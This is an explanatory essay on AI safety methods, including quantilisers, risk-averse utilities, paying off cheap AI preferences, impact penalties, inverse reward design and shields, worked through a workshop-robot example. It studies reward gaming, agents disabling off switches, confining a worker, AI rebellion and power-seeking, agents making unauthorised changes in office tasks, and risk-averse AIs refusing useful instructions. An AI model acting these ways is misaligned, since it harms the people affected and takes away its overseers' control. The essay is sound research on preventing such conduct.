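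Another problem with satisficers is that one might build a maximiser to reach its threshold, since maximising is a very effective way to do so. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this an obvious objection and introduces a more careful version of satisficing, the quantiliser, by the researcher Jessica Taylor.

A quantiliser starts from a trusted probability distribution γ over plans, which might reflect how likely a human worker would be to carry out each one. It ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the probability (the top 10% if *q* = 0.1), and draws a plan at random from what it has kept. This favours high-scoring plans, but a plan that is very improbable under γ stays improbable however well it scores.

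Taylor proved that expected harm is at most 1/*q* times what it would be under γ. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the key step. Let $Q(p)$ be the probability that the quantiliser picks plan *p*. Plans below the cut-off get probability 0. Plans above it keep their share of γ, scaled up by 1/*q* so that the total comes to 1. The plan on the cut-off gets whatever is left over, which is never more than its own scaled-up share. For every plan, then,

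$$Q(p) \le \frac{\gamma(p)}{q}.$$

Let $h(p)$ be the expected harm of plan *p*, which cannot be negative. Multiplying both sides by $h(p)$ and adding up over all plans gives

$$\sum_p Q(p)\,h(p) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_p \gamma(p)\,h(p).$$

The left side is the quantiliser's expected harm, and the right side is 1/*q* times the expected harm under γ. The proof does not use the score, so the limit holds however badly the designers wrote the reward.

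Suppose people in the workshop would follow plan A 90% of the time, B 9%, C 0.9% and D 0.1%. The chance of injury is then 0.09 × 2% + 0.009 × 30% + 0.001 × 50%, or 0.5%. Under R2, plans D, C and B make up exactly the top 10%. With *q* = 0.1, the quantiliser therefore picks B 90% of the time, C 9% and D 1%, and the chance of injury rises to 5%. A maximiser picks plan D, which has a 50% chance of injury.

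| *q* | Expected cubes | Chance of injury | Limit set by the theorem | Intended utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies γ) | 9.08 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.1 |
| 0.1 | 9.80 | 5% | 5% | −40.2 |
| 0.01 | 9.82 | 32% | 50% | −310.2 |
| 0.001 (always plan D) | 10 | 50% | no limit | −490 |

(At *q* = 0.01, the tie between plans B and C matters. The table assumes that the robot ranks C higher. If it ranks B higher, the chance of injury is 6.8%.)

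At *q* = 0.1, the harm equals the theorem's limit because the one plan that the quantiliser discarded was the harmless one. The quantiliser is far safer than the maximiser here but much worse than simple copying, because it gains less than one extra cube for ten times the danger. Quantilising helps when most of the high-scoring plans are harmless and only a few are dreadful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. It also warns that lowering *q* appears to improve performance while the risk rises, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the table, lowering *q* from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 0.02 of a cube and can multiply the injuries by more than six.

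### How far the guarantee reaches

If designers know nothing about the unwritten part of their objective except its average cost under γ, no other method does better for the same limit on harm. Carey examines when that holds. He splits true performance into the written score and an unknown remainder, and assumes that the demonstrations lose at most *k* from the remainder on average. If the reward only omits harms, the remainder is never above zero, and the quantiliser's true performance is at least

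$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{written score}] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

In the workshop, *k* is 1,000 × 0.5% = 5, so for *q* = 0.1 the guarantee is 9.8 − 50 = −40.2, the value in the table.

The guarantee disappears if the reward might also omit benefits of unlimited size. People's average performance could then look acceptable because some of their plans have unscored benefits that offset terrible harm from others. A quantiliser might discard the beneficial plans and keep the harmful ones, so only exact copying keeps a guarantee. If the omitted harms are limited but the omitted benefits are not, either copying or maximising has a better guarantee than anything in between.

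Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. The maximisers gamed the reward in all three, and the quantilisers outperformed them. The quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 was also substantially better at hopping than plain imitation of the human demonstrations, but the quantilisers were somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Only pinball had any theoretical guarantee. The quantilisers were neural networks trained on a sample of demonstrations, so they only approximated the rule that the theorem covers.

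An earlier experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) used a grid with up to four goal tiles worth 0.9 each and one faulty tile that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. A standard learning agent spent almost all its time on the faulty tile. A quantilising agent collected about the same displayed reward and far more true reward, though its results varied much more between runs.

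Best-of-N sampling, already common with language models, is close to quantilising. A model writes N answers and a scoring program picks the best. An answer can win only if the model writes it, so its chance of winning is at most N times its chance in a single draw, and harm is at most N times the model's usual level. If the workshop robot drew ten plans from γ and took the best under R2, with ties settled at random, it would injure the worker 3.4% of the time. As N grows, the limit loosens and the scorer's mistakes matter more. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) therefore adds pessimism to the selection, using a method based on a technique for detecting unfamiliar inputs. It proves that this improves on ordinary best-of-N, though only in a simplified model that is not meant to represent real language models.

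All of these methods need a trustworthy γ, and *Embedded Agency* asks where one would come from. A γ based on human workers would include their bad habits, which a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 could make up to ten times as likely. MIRI also reports that Taylor's quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. If a disaster takes two rare choices in a row and the robot quantilises each separately with *q* = 0.1, each choice becomes up to ten times as likely and the pair up to a hundred times. A quantiliser that builds a successor also has no special reason to make it a quantiliser. MIRI responds to the related worry about delegating to a maximiser by suggesting that such delegation may be very unlikely under γ, but this again depends on γ.

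### Risk aversion

A risk-averse agent gives up some of its average gain in exchange for a more certain one. In the workshop, such an agent favours plan D, which delivers ten cubes every time. Its caution does not extend to the worker's injury, because R2 does not count it. The same problem would affect training methods that concentrate on the worst outcomes, since even the worst tenth of plan D's shifts, as measured by R2, end with a full tray. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, in which a setting controls how much weight the model puts on its lowest-scoring results.

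Risk aversion helps when the harmful plan could fail and leave the robot worse off. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the worker gets past the bench, switches the robot off and leaves it with no cubes. Plan D then averages 9.9 cubes, still the highest of any plan. Now let the robot's utility for *n* cubes be $1 - e^{-0.5n}$, which rises steeply for the first few cubes and then flattens. If plan A always yields exactly nine cubes, its utility is 0.989 and plan D's expected utility is 0.983, so the robot prefers plan A to barring the door.

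Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and Will MacAskill, proposes this kind of utility function as a second line of defence for AIs whose goals turn out wrong. The function would apply to the resources an AI controls, such as money and computing power, and would make a modest salary more attractive than rebellion. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing the universe and a 51% chance that people would honour an offer of payment. If its utility is proportional to its resources, the offer has to exceed about 98% of the universe, because 51% of the offer must be more than 50% of the universe. If its utility is $1 - e^{-0.01w}$ for a wealth of *w* dollars, an offer of $394 is enough, which comes to about 10 cents a day when spread out as a wage. Utility can never exceed 1, so the expected utility of rebelling is at most 0.5, while that of the offer is just over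 0.5.

This function has constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, meaning that the agent makes the same choices however rich it already is. Trainers can therefore work out the right choice in any gamble without knowing what else the AI owns or expects. The coefficient also doesn't need to be precise. An AI with a coefficient 10,000 times smaller would want about $3.94 million, which Forethought thinks could still be affordable for very capable labour.

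But the coefficient can be too large. At 0.01, the AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 99% chance of stealing $10, but at 0.1 it chooses to steal the $10. Forethought acknowledges that a risk-averse AI might also refuse useful instructions that slightly raise the chance of some catastrophe. No payment will dissuade an AI from rebelling if it is more confident of winning than of being paid, because the utility it gets from the payment is limited too. A reader asked whether AIs would then wait to rebel until nobody could stop them, which would deprive people of early warnings. Forethought replied that an AI could provide similar evidence by revealing its misalignment in return for payment. People might still find a paid confession less alarming than a failed revolt.

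In the same exchange, Forethought pointed out that nobody yet knows how to train a quantiliser. Work on training risk aversion is further along. Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on examples of cautious choices with small sums, and the models remained partly cautious with astronomical ones. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead wrote a short description of a risk-averse character, including the CARA formula, and trained four models to behave as if they were always given that description.

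The researchers then changed the form of the questions, for instance by placing the decision within a longer task or having the model act through a software tool. On two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, against 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original question format. On two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers picked the best of a dozen descriptions. One Gemma model became so cautious that it turned down every favourable gamble in a test of calibration. All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, an unintended effect. Thornley is an author of both this study and the proposal, so independent tests would be valuable.

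Ordinary training seems to push in the other direction. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a coin toss for 20 or nothing. OpenAI's full-size GPT-4.1 valued the toss at 7.57 tokens, and GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.49, which the researchers count as perfectly risk-neutral. Newer models more often just calculated the expected value, whatever the subject. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, an exception, was more risk-averse, but its answers also varied more with the question's wording and layout. Its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to choose at all.

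These answers concern lotteries, nearly all hypothetical and all with even odds. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that these answers may not predict what a model does when it can act, and nobody can safely test whether caution over small sums extends to a real chance of taking control.

### Cheaply satisfied preferences

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) makes a related proposal to give an AI most of what it wants in advance. The proposal is based on the observation that some unintended preferences take few resources to satisfy. For example, an AI that has come to care about high scores can be satisfied by giving it a high score. Developers would do this at the end of every task unless they caught the AI undermining their control, and would add a small bonus for good work.

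In the workshop, the designers could give the robot 9.9 points for any shift in which they find nothing wrong, plus 0.01 for each red cube. Plan A then earns 9.99 points. The gentler version of plan D, in which the robot bars the door but pauses for the worker, earns 10 if nobody finds out and 0 otherwise, so it is worth trying only if the chance of discovery is below 0.1%. If the designers kept R2 and only cancelled the robot's points on discovery, the plan would be worth trying at any chance below 10%. The drawback of the narrower reward is that the robot earns 9.9 points for doing nothing, and painting the whole tray adds only 0.1. Redwood Research recognises that satisfied AIs might try less hard and suggests testing for this before relying on the method.

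To find the right payment, developers would offer the AI real choices between a guaranteed reward and, say, a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most. They would raise the guaranteed reward until the AI was indifferent between the two. If all its unintended preferences were cheap to satisfy, the AI should not rebel unless its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times the probability it assigned to being paid. If it were 90% confident that the developers would keep their word, the threshold would be about 89%.

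Finding out an AI's preferences may be harder than paying to satisfy them. The person who proposed the procedure tried it twice on Claude Opus 4.6, which generally denied having preferences of its own. In one attempt it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for finishing the task, and in the other it declined both options.

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that one insatiable preference is enough to make the bargain fail. People need only so much oxygen, but someone who also wants to improve the world will always have more to do. Likewise, an AI with many limited preferences and one unlimited preference will always want more. Redwood Research accepts a version of this. If 90% of an AI's motivation takes few resources to satisfy and 10% is a drive for power, satisfying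 the 90% leaves the AI seeking power, restrained mainly by its fear of losing what it receives under the bargain. Developers would therefore need to show that almost none of the AI's unintended preferences take many resources to satisfy, which the proposal concedes is notably harder than finding the ones that take few.

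## Penalising side effects and treating the reward as evidence

After the designers narrowed the reward, the worker was still locked in under the gentler version of plan D, because they had never listed confinement as a harm. They can guard against harms they haven't listed by penalising the robot for changing the world in general, or by having it treat the written reward as evidence of what they meant.

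### A baseline and a measure of difference

An impact penalty takes points away according to how far the robot has moved the world from some reference state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the robot's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here *r* is the task reward, $s'$ is the baseline, or reference state, *d* measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and β sets how heavily that deviation is weighted. Designers choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately, and either choice can give the robot an incentive to misbehave.

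Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, took as their baseline the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. Their AI maximises $U = u - \mu R$, where *u* is the task, *R* is the impact and μ is the weight. They cap *u*, as R2 caps the cubes, so that no gain on the task can pay for an enormous impact. To measure impact, they would describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If X is the event that the AI is switched on and $V_w$ is the list of values that the variables take in world *w*, one of their measures is

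$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

If the only variable is whether the worker gets home by seven, and the probability is 95% with the robot off and 5% under plan D, then *R* is 0.9. With enough variables, the hope is that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. Because the measure uses probabilities, it also leaves out effects the AI could not have predicted. If an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits and this happens to swing a close election, its impact still counts as low.

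Armstrong and Levinstein think it is unsafe to set μ in the obvious way, by starting so high that the AI does nothing and then lowering it until the AI does something useful. The designers could lower μ a million times without any effect, and the next step could take the AI straight from doing nothing to being dangerous. For some tasks, there may be no safe setting.

### Attainable utility preservation

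Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, measures changes in what the robot could achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) observe in *Conservative Agency* that designers usually correct a bad reward once they see what it does. The correction comes too late if the robot has already broken equipment. Nobody knows in advance what the corrected reward will be, but broken equipment and spilled paint get in the way of many goals. A robot that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

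The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, $R_1$ to $R_n$, which can be random. The robot then maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The first term is the written reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the largest total of auxiliary reward *i*, with later rewards discounted, that the robot could expect to collect if it took action *a* and then pursued only that reward. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. Each term in the upper sum therefore measures how much the action changes the robot's ability to collect one auxiliary reward. Dividing by the lower sum removes the effect of the units, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The robot calculates how much of each auxiliary reward it could collect but never pursues any of them.

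In the workshop, suppose there are three auxiliary goals, each worth 1: lining up ten white cubes, sorting the unpainted stock in the storeroom, and lifting a crate with the worker's help. For simplicity, each plan counts as a single choice. Unless the robot has barred the door, there is a 20% chance that the worker ends the shift before the robot could finish an auxiliary goal. The table gives the robot's chance of achieving each goal under each plan. The last row is the gentler plan D, in which the robot bars the door, leaves the storeroom alone and hurts nobody.

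| Plan | White cubes | Stock | Crate | Total change | Change ÷ 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| A. Pause near the worker | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| B. Never pause | 0 | 0.8 | 0.784 | 0.816 | 0.34 |
| C. Paint everything in reach | 0 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 1.04 | 0.43 |
| D. Bar the door, paint the storeroom | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.79 |
| Gentler D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

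The gentler plan D takes away no more of the robot's abilities than plan A does. Its penalty is larger because barring the door raises two of the chances from 0.8 to 1, and AUP counts increases as well as decreases. Turner and colleagues included increases because a robot that avoids being switched off can do more than one that is switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from avoiding shutdown.

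With R2 as the written reward, the gentler plan D scores highest until λ reaches 1.25, plan B scores highest from there to about 28.8, and doing nothing scores highest above that. Plan A never scores highest. If the designers lowered λ from a high setting, the robot would switch directly from doing nothing to plan B, which injures the worker in one shift out of fifty. This is the sort of jump that Armstrong and Levinstein feared.

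The penalty barely lowers plan B's score because a 2% chance of injury hardly changes what the robot can do. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes AUP as penalising changes in the agent's own ability to pursue other goals, so the worker's health counts only as far as the robot could use the worker. The designers can fill this gap with the hand-written penalty for injury, while AUP covers the confinement they overlooked. If the injury penalty has a weight of 50, plan A scores highest for any λ between 6 and 27.

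These calculations assume that a robot that does nothing goes on doing nothing. The formula compares an action with only one step of inaction, and a robot that waits one step can still bar the door afterwards, so waiting and barring score almost equally on the auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which a robot can disable its own shutdown. With the discount factor of 0.996 from their experiments, the one-step penalty for disabling it is 1, while a comparison with actually being shut down gives a penalty of 250. They solve this by using a model of the environment to predict the results of several steps of inaction.

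### Undone work and unwanted interference

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds. In three of them, the agent had to avoid, respectively, pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, and disabling its off switch. In the fourth, it earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt and had to avoid putting the vase back. In the fifth, it had to let a pallet reach a person. The AUP variants in the table differ in their baseline and in whether they count increases in ability.

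| Variant | Baseline | Changes counted | Failed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with a model | Doing nothing at this step | Rises and falls | None |
| AUP looking one step ahead | Doing nothing at this step | Rises and falls | Off switch |
| AUP, falls only | Doing nothing at this step | Falls | Off switch |
| AUP, inaction | Never having acted | Rises and falls | Vase |
| AUP, starting state | The world at the start | Rises and falls | Off switch, pallet |
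| Relative reachability | Never having acted | Falls | Off switch, vase |
| No penalty | None | None | Crate, person, off switch |

Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure called relative reachability. It averages, over all possible states, how much harder the agent has made it to reach each one.

The vase example shows a problem called offsetting. The vase would have fallen and broken if the agent had never acted, so once the agent saves it, the intact vase deviates from the baseline and is penalised at every step. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to stop the penalty. In the workshop, a robot with this baseline would have a reason to strip the paint off the cubes as soon as the designers had counted them. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalties with this baseline in a similar vase environment and found offsetting with five of them.

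A robot can also prevent changes that other people want. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot is penalised for any change it fails to prevent, whoever causes it. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. Agents that used this baseline with either relative reachability or AUP's measure took the sushi off the belt before the customer could eat it. In the workshop, the worker is inside when the shift starts, so the penalty itself could give the robot a reason to bar the door when the worker is due to go home.

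Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids both problems, because the agent is penalised only once for saving the vase and never for the customer's lunch. But Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues describe a weakness of this baseline in a later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). They imagine an agent that opens the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so it has no reason to go back and close the door. They recommend returning to the older baseline, in which the agent never acted. That gives the agent a reason to close the door, but in the 2018 experiments it also gave agents a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Both actions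 undo an earlier effect, so the penalty would need some information about which effects people wanted to tell them apart.

The 2020 paper also offers a test for interference. The test removes the task reward, leaving only the penalty, and checks whether the agent could score better by doing anything other than the default. If it could, the penalty itself encourages interference. The paper's own method replaces the penalty with a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable, and counts a task only if it would have been achievable by default. In a puzzle with two boxes, an agent without this reward caused two side effects per episode. The exact method reduced that to zero, and a neural-network approximation, which larger puzzles required, reduced it to about 0.5.

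### Tasks that need a large effect

A penalty strong enough to stop the robot from painting the storeroom would also stop a robot whose job was to paint it. Armstrong and Levinstein consider a more extreme case, in which an AI must aim a laser at an asteroid about to hit the Earth. Saving the planet changes almost every variable, so a low-impact AI would refuse.

They could exempt the AI's answer from the penalty. The AI would then have no reason to gain influence by other routes, but the answer itself could be as dangerous as it would be without the penalty. Their more ingenious proposal uses two AIs. Alice supplies one coordinate for the laser and Bob the other. Each is penalised only for the impact it would have if the other were switched off. The laser would then miss without the second coordinate, so supplying the first would have little impact. Both AIs therefore answer correctly, and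 the laser hits the asteroid.

This works only if neither AI can see that the other is on. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that the behaviour of two robots moving around the same room would become undefined. The scheme also requires the designers to know which large effect they want and to divide it into harmless halves. A pair of coordinates is easy to divide, but it is hard to see how anyone would divide a year's work in a factory.

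### SafeLife and later work

The gridworlds had dozens of states, whereas SafeLife, the game in which Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried AUP in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, has billions. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for creating grey cells or removing red ones, but the written reward ignores the fragile green patterns also on the grid. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

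The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's view of the game into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how its actions affected that reward, and then trained on the AUP reward. The table compares the results with those of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the written reward alone.

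| Task | Reward against PPO | Side effects against PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | Higher | 28% |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | Lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |

The researchers also tested a simpler penalty, which applied to every cell that differed from its starting state. In two of the three tasks without random cells, the agent caused fewer side effects with this penalty than with AUP, but it also earned less reward. In the task with random cells, it usually earned no reward. AUP's advantage was therefore clearest where the world changes by itself, as it does in a real workshop.

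In a separate set of runs on the first task, AUP kept 98% of PPO's reward and caused just over half of PPO's side effects, a smaller improvement than in the main comparison. Raising the final penalty strength, λ, from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the reward from 30.9 to 12.1, and at 5 the agent stopped moving. Using eight auxiliary rewards instead of one cut the reward to 0.2, although extra auxiliary rewards had been harmless in the gridworlds. The main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on. Turner reported that results varied a lot between sets of levels, could not explain why one auxiliary reward was enough, and remained "somewhat pessimistic" about using impact penalties directly on very capable AI.

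Later researchers have reused parts of the method without settling how to define impact. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) still calls a formal definition elusive. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline despite the problem with the open door. For language-model agents, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjusts λ automatically after each violation.

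### The written reward as evidence

An impact penalty leaves the written reward unchanged and adds a separate term to discourage side effects. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) question the written reward itself. Designers write a reward with particular settings in mind and check that it works there. It is therefore good evidence of what they want in those settings, but little or no evidence of what they want in situations they did not picture.

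The method describes behaviour by a list of features φ, such as the number of red cubes, and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, $w \cdot \phi$. Suppose the designers write the weights $\tilde w$. In the setting they had in mind, a robot with those weights would produce some average features $\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$. By the designers' true standards, that behaviour is worth $w \cdot \tilde\phi(\tilde w)$. The central assumption is that designers are more likely to write a reward the better the behaviour it produces there:

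$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi(\tilde w)\right)}{\sum_{v} \exp\left(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi(v)\right)}.$$

The sum covers every reward *v* that the designers might have written, and β represents how good they are at writing rewards. At β = 0 they choose blindly, and at a very high β they always choose the best. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round, from the probability of the written reward to the probability of the true one:

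$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w)\, P(w).$$

Now suppose the designers write R2 while picturing an empty workshop. The robot considers two features, red cubes and injuries. The true weight on a red cube might be 1 or, if the designers wanted the cubes to stay white, −1. The true weight on an injury might be 1,000, 0 or −1,000, since the robot has no evidence that injuries are bad. It starts by giving all six combinations the same probability. The designers could have written a reward for red cubes or one for white cubes. In an empty workshop, the first produces ten red cubes, the second produces none, and neither leads to injuries.

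With β = 1, designers would write the first reward with probability $e^{10}/(e^{10}+1)$, or 99.995%, if they want red cubes, and 0.005% if they want white ones. After seeing that reward, the robot is therefore almost certain that they want red cubes. The weight on injuries doesn't affect these probabilities, because nobody can get hurt in an empty room, so each of its three possible values keeps its original probability of one third.

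When the worker walks in, a robot that maximises its average score over all the possible weights still picks plan D. The weights of 1,000 and −1,000 cancel out, so the plans score 9, 9.8, 9.8 and 10, as before. Uncertainty helps only if the robot is also cautious about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot draw a sample of possible weights and judge each plan by the worst of them. If the sample includes −1,000, plans A to D score 9, −10.2, −290.2 and −490. These scores equal the plans' intended utilities, so the robot picks plan A, although nobody wrote anything about injuries.

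This kind of caution depends on where zero is set for each feature. Suppose the robot's second feature were "the worker is unhurt", with the same three possible weights. The worst case would then be that the designers dislike an unhurt worker, and plan D would score highest, at −490 against −991 for plan A. To prevent such reversals, the robot has to measure features against a reference point. In the researchers' tests, the best reference was the average behaviour in the design setting. Nobody got hurt in the empty workshop, so measuring from there restores the original scores, and the robot chooses plan A again.

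### Lava, and what the method assumes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in simulated landscapes. The designer pictures dirt, grass and a target, and writes a reward for reaching the target and staying off the grass. The test landscapes are 5% lava, which the designer forgot about. In the simplest version, the robot has a separate feature for lava. In another, two sensors that gave matching readings in the design setting give different readings for lava, which one registers as the target and the other as grass. In the harder versions, the robot has only 50 raw measurements for each patch of ground and no feature for lava.

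Robots that followed the written reward literally entered the lava more often than robots that used inverse reward design with cautious planning. The method worked less well when the designer had based the reward on a program that sorts terrain into the three familiar types. Such a program has to classify lava as one of those types, and sometimes classifies it as a target.

The robot is cautious about good surprises as well as bad ones. It would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as it avoids lava, and the workshop robot would leave a second tray of cubes unpainted even if painting them would have delighted the designers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot to need to ask its designers about such cases.

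The method can't account for a possibility that the prior P(*w*) rules out. If the robot had given the weight of −1,000 a probability of one in 10,000 instead of one in three, a sample of 20 would miss it 99.8% of the time, and the robot would usually be as reckless as before. The method also works only if the true reward is roughly a weighted sum of the features the robot has. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain described only by its colour values, where probably no weighted sum would represent the true reward well.

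The assumed model of the designer can do more damage. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the method treats the written reward as correct for the design setting. Suppose the designers pictured a workshop with the worker in it but forgot to penalise injuries. In that setting, R2 produces plan D, while R2 with a sufficient penalty produces plan A. The formula gives a probability of about $10^{-217}$ that designers who cared about the worker would have chosen R2 without the penalty. The robot would therefore treat the oversight as overwhelming evidence that its designers do not mind injuries, because the model allows for random errors but not for a whole team forgetting the same thing. The researchers say they want to study such systematic errors and test the method with human designers.

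### Learning from people's judgement

Both methods try to protect the worker without asking anyone about the worker. In the comments on Arbital's pink-cars page, the researcher Paul Christiano proposed the alternative of having people reject harmful plans during training. He treats an instruction such as "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve. In the workshop, people would reject plan D because they could see the bench against the door, and they would not need a definition of impact.

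Christiano argues that this turns a vague philosophical question into a precise technical one, since avoiding side effects becomes a matter of earning more reward. He adds that hand-coded solutions have tended to do worse than learned ones. He thinks people today should work on problems that learning can't solve, because future researchers will have more powerful learning systems.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the commenter who feared that the answer might come too late, explains why early results might not settle the dispute. If early systems misbehave, Christiano could say that better prediction will fix them, and even if he is right, the world might end first. If they seem to behave perfectly, Yudkowsky could reply that the test problems were too similar to the training problems for the results to be evidence about the situations that matter most. He also worries about relying on a system whose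 workings nobody understands, though he does not object to trying both approaches at once. Krakovna and colleagues share some of this doubt. They expect the result to depend on how varied the supervised situations are, and suggest combining a general penalty with human feedback so that people have less to teach.

Current language models offer a partial test, since developers train them partly on people's judgements of their answers. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. All the requests were harmless, but each task contained a trap, such as two emails with the same subject. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. When a request was ambiguous, they acted without asking 38.8% of the time, although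 they were instructed to ask. They made unauthorised changes in 8.4% of runs with other traps.

These figures count unauthorised changes, not harm, and the traps make them a poor guide to ordinary use. They fit Christiano's expectation in that the models usually stayed within bounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro overstepped in 5.5% of runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9%, which also suggests that there is room to improve. But the study does not test the case that worries Yudkowsky, because office tasks are close to what such models see in training and a wrongly forwarded email is a small mistake.

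## Limiting what the robot can do

Impact penalties and inverse reward design change how the robot scores its plans. Designers can also leave R2 as it is and restrict what the robot can do, so that the plans they fear never become available.

Designers can limit a robot's actions through hardware. An arm bolted to the floor beside the tray cannot reach the door, whatever its objective and however good its planner. Designers can also use software that refuses any command not on a permitted list. A more selective program, called a shield, overrides only commands that would be unsafe at that moment. Designers can instead leave every action available and limit the results, for example by requiring the chance of injury to stay below 1% per shift.

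Researchers have designed action sets for safety since at least 1993. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*, Singh, Barto and colleagues (1993) chose a learning agent's actions to exclude most of the unacceptable policies. These actions were more abstract than usual. In the workshop, "paint the next cube" might replace separate commands for each joint. The researchers accepted that limiting the actions might make the agent miss the best solution.

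### The four plans with fewer actions

Suppose the designers remove every action that would bar the door, and then every action that sprays anything off the tray.

| Limits in force | Plans left | Choice under R2 | Expected cubes | Chance of injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, D | D | 10 | 50% |
| No barring the door | A, B, C | B or C | 9.8 | 2% or 30% |
| Also no spraying off the tray | A, B | B | 9.8 | 2% |
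| Also a forced stop when someone is near | A | A | 9 | 0 |

Removing the two kinds of action raises the intended utility from −490 to −10.2, which is most of the possible improvement. It also removes the gentler version of plan D, which needs the door too. But the robot still picks plan B, which uses only actions the designers wanted, since spraying cubes on the tray is the robot's job. Whether the spray hurts anyone depends on where the worker is standing, which the forced stop can take into account but a plain list of actions cannot.

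Even a ban on barring the door is hard to write as a list of forbidden actions. At the level of motor commands, barring the door might mean pushing a bench three metres to the east. If the list forbids moving the bench, the robot could use a trolley instead. A zone around the door that the robot cannot enter or push things into is safer, because it doesn't depend on which object the robot uses.

The limits also leave the robot's incentives unchanged. With the forced stop in place, the robot loses one cube per shift because of the worker's visits. Under R2 it would gain from any permitted action that kept the worker away, such as running a noisy compressor.

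### Shields

The forced stop is a simple shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute shields from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the surroundings. The method treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings and the robot take turns, and the robot loses if it reaches an unsafe state. The shield allows only actions that leave the robot able to avoid losing, whatever the surroundings do.

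A shield must therefore act early. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge. In the workshop, suppose paint hangs in the air for one second after the nozzle closes, and the worker can walk 1.6 metres in that time. The shield then has to close the nozzle while the worker is still 1.6 metres from the spray, in case the next step is towards the tray.

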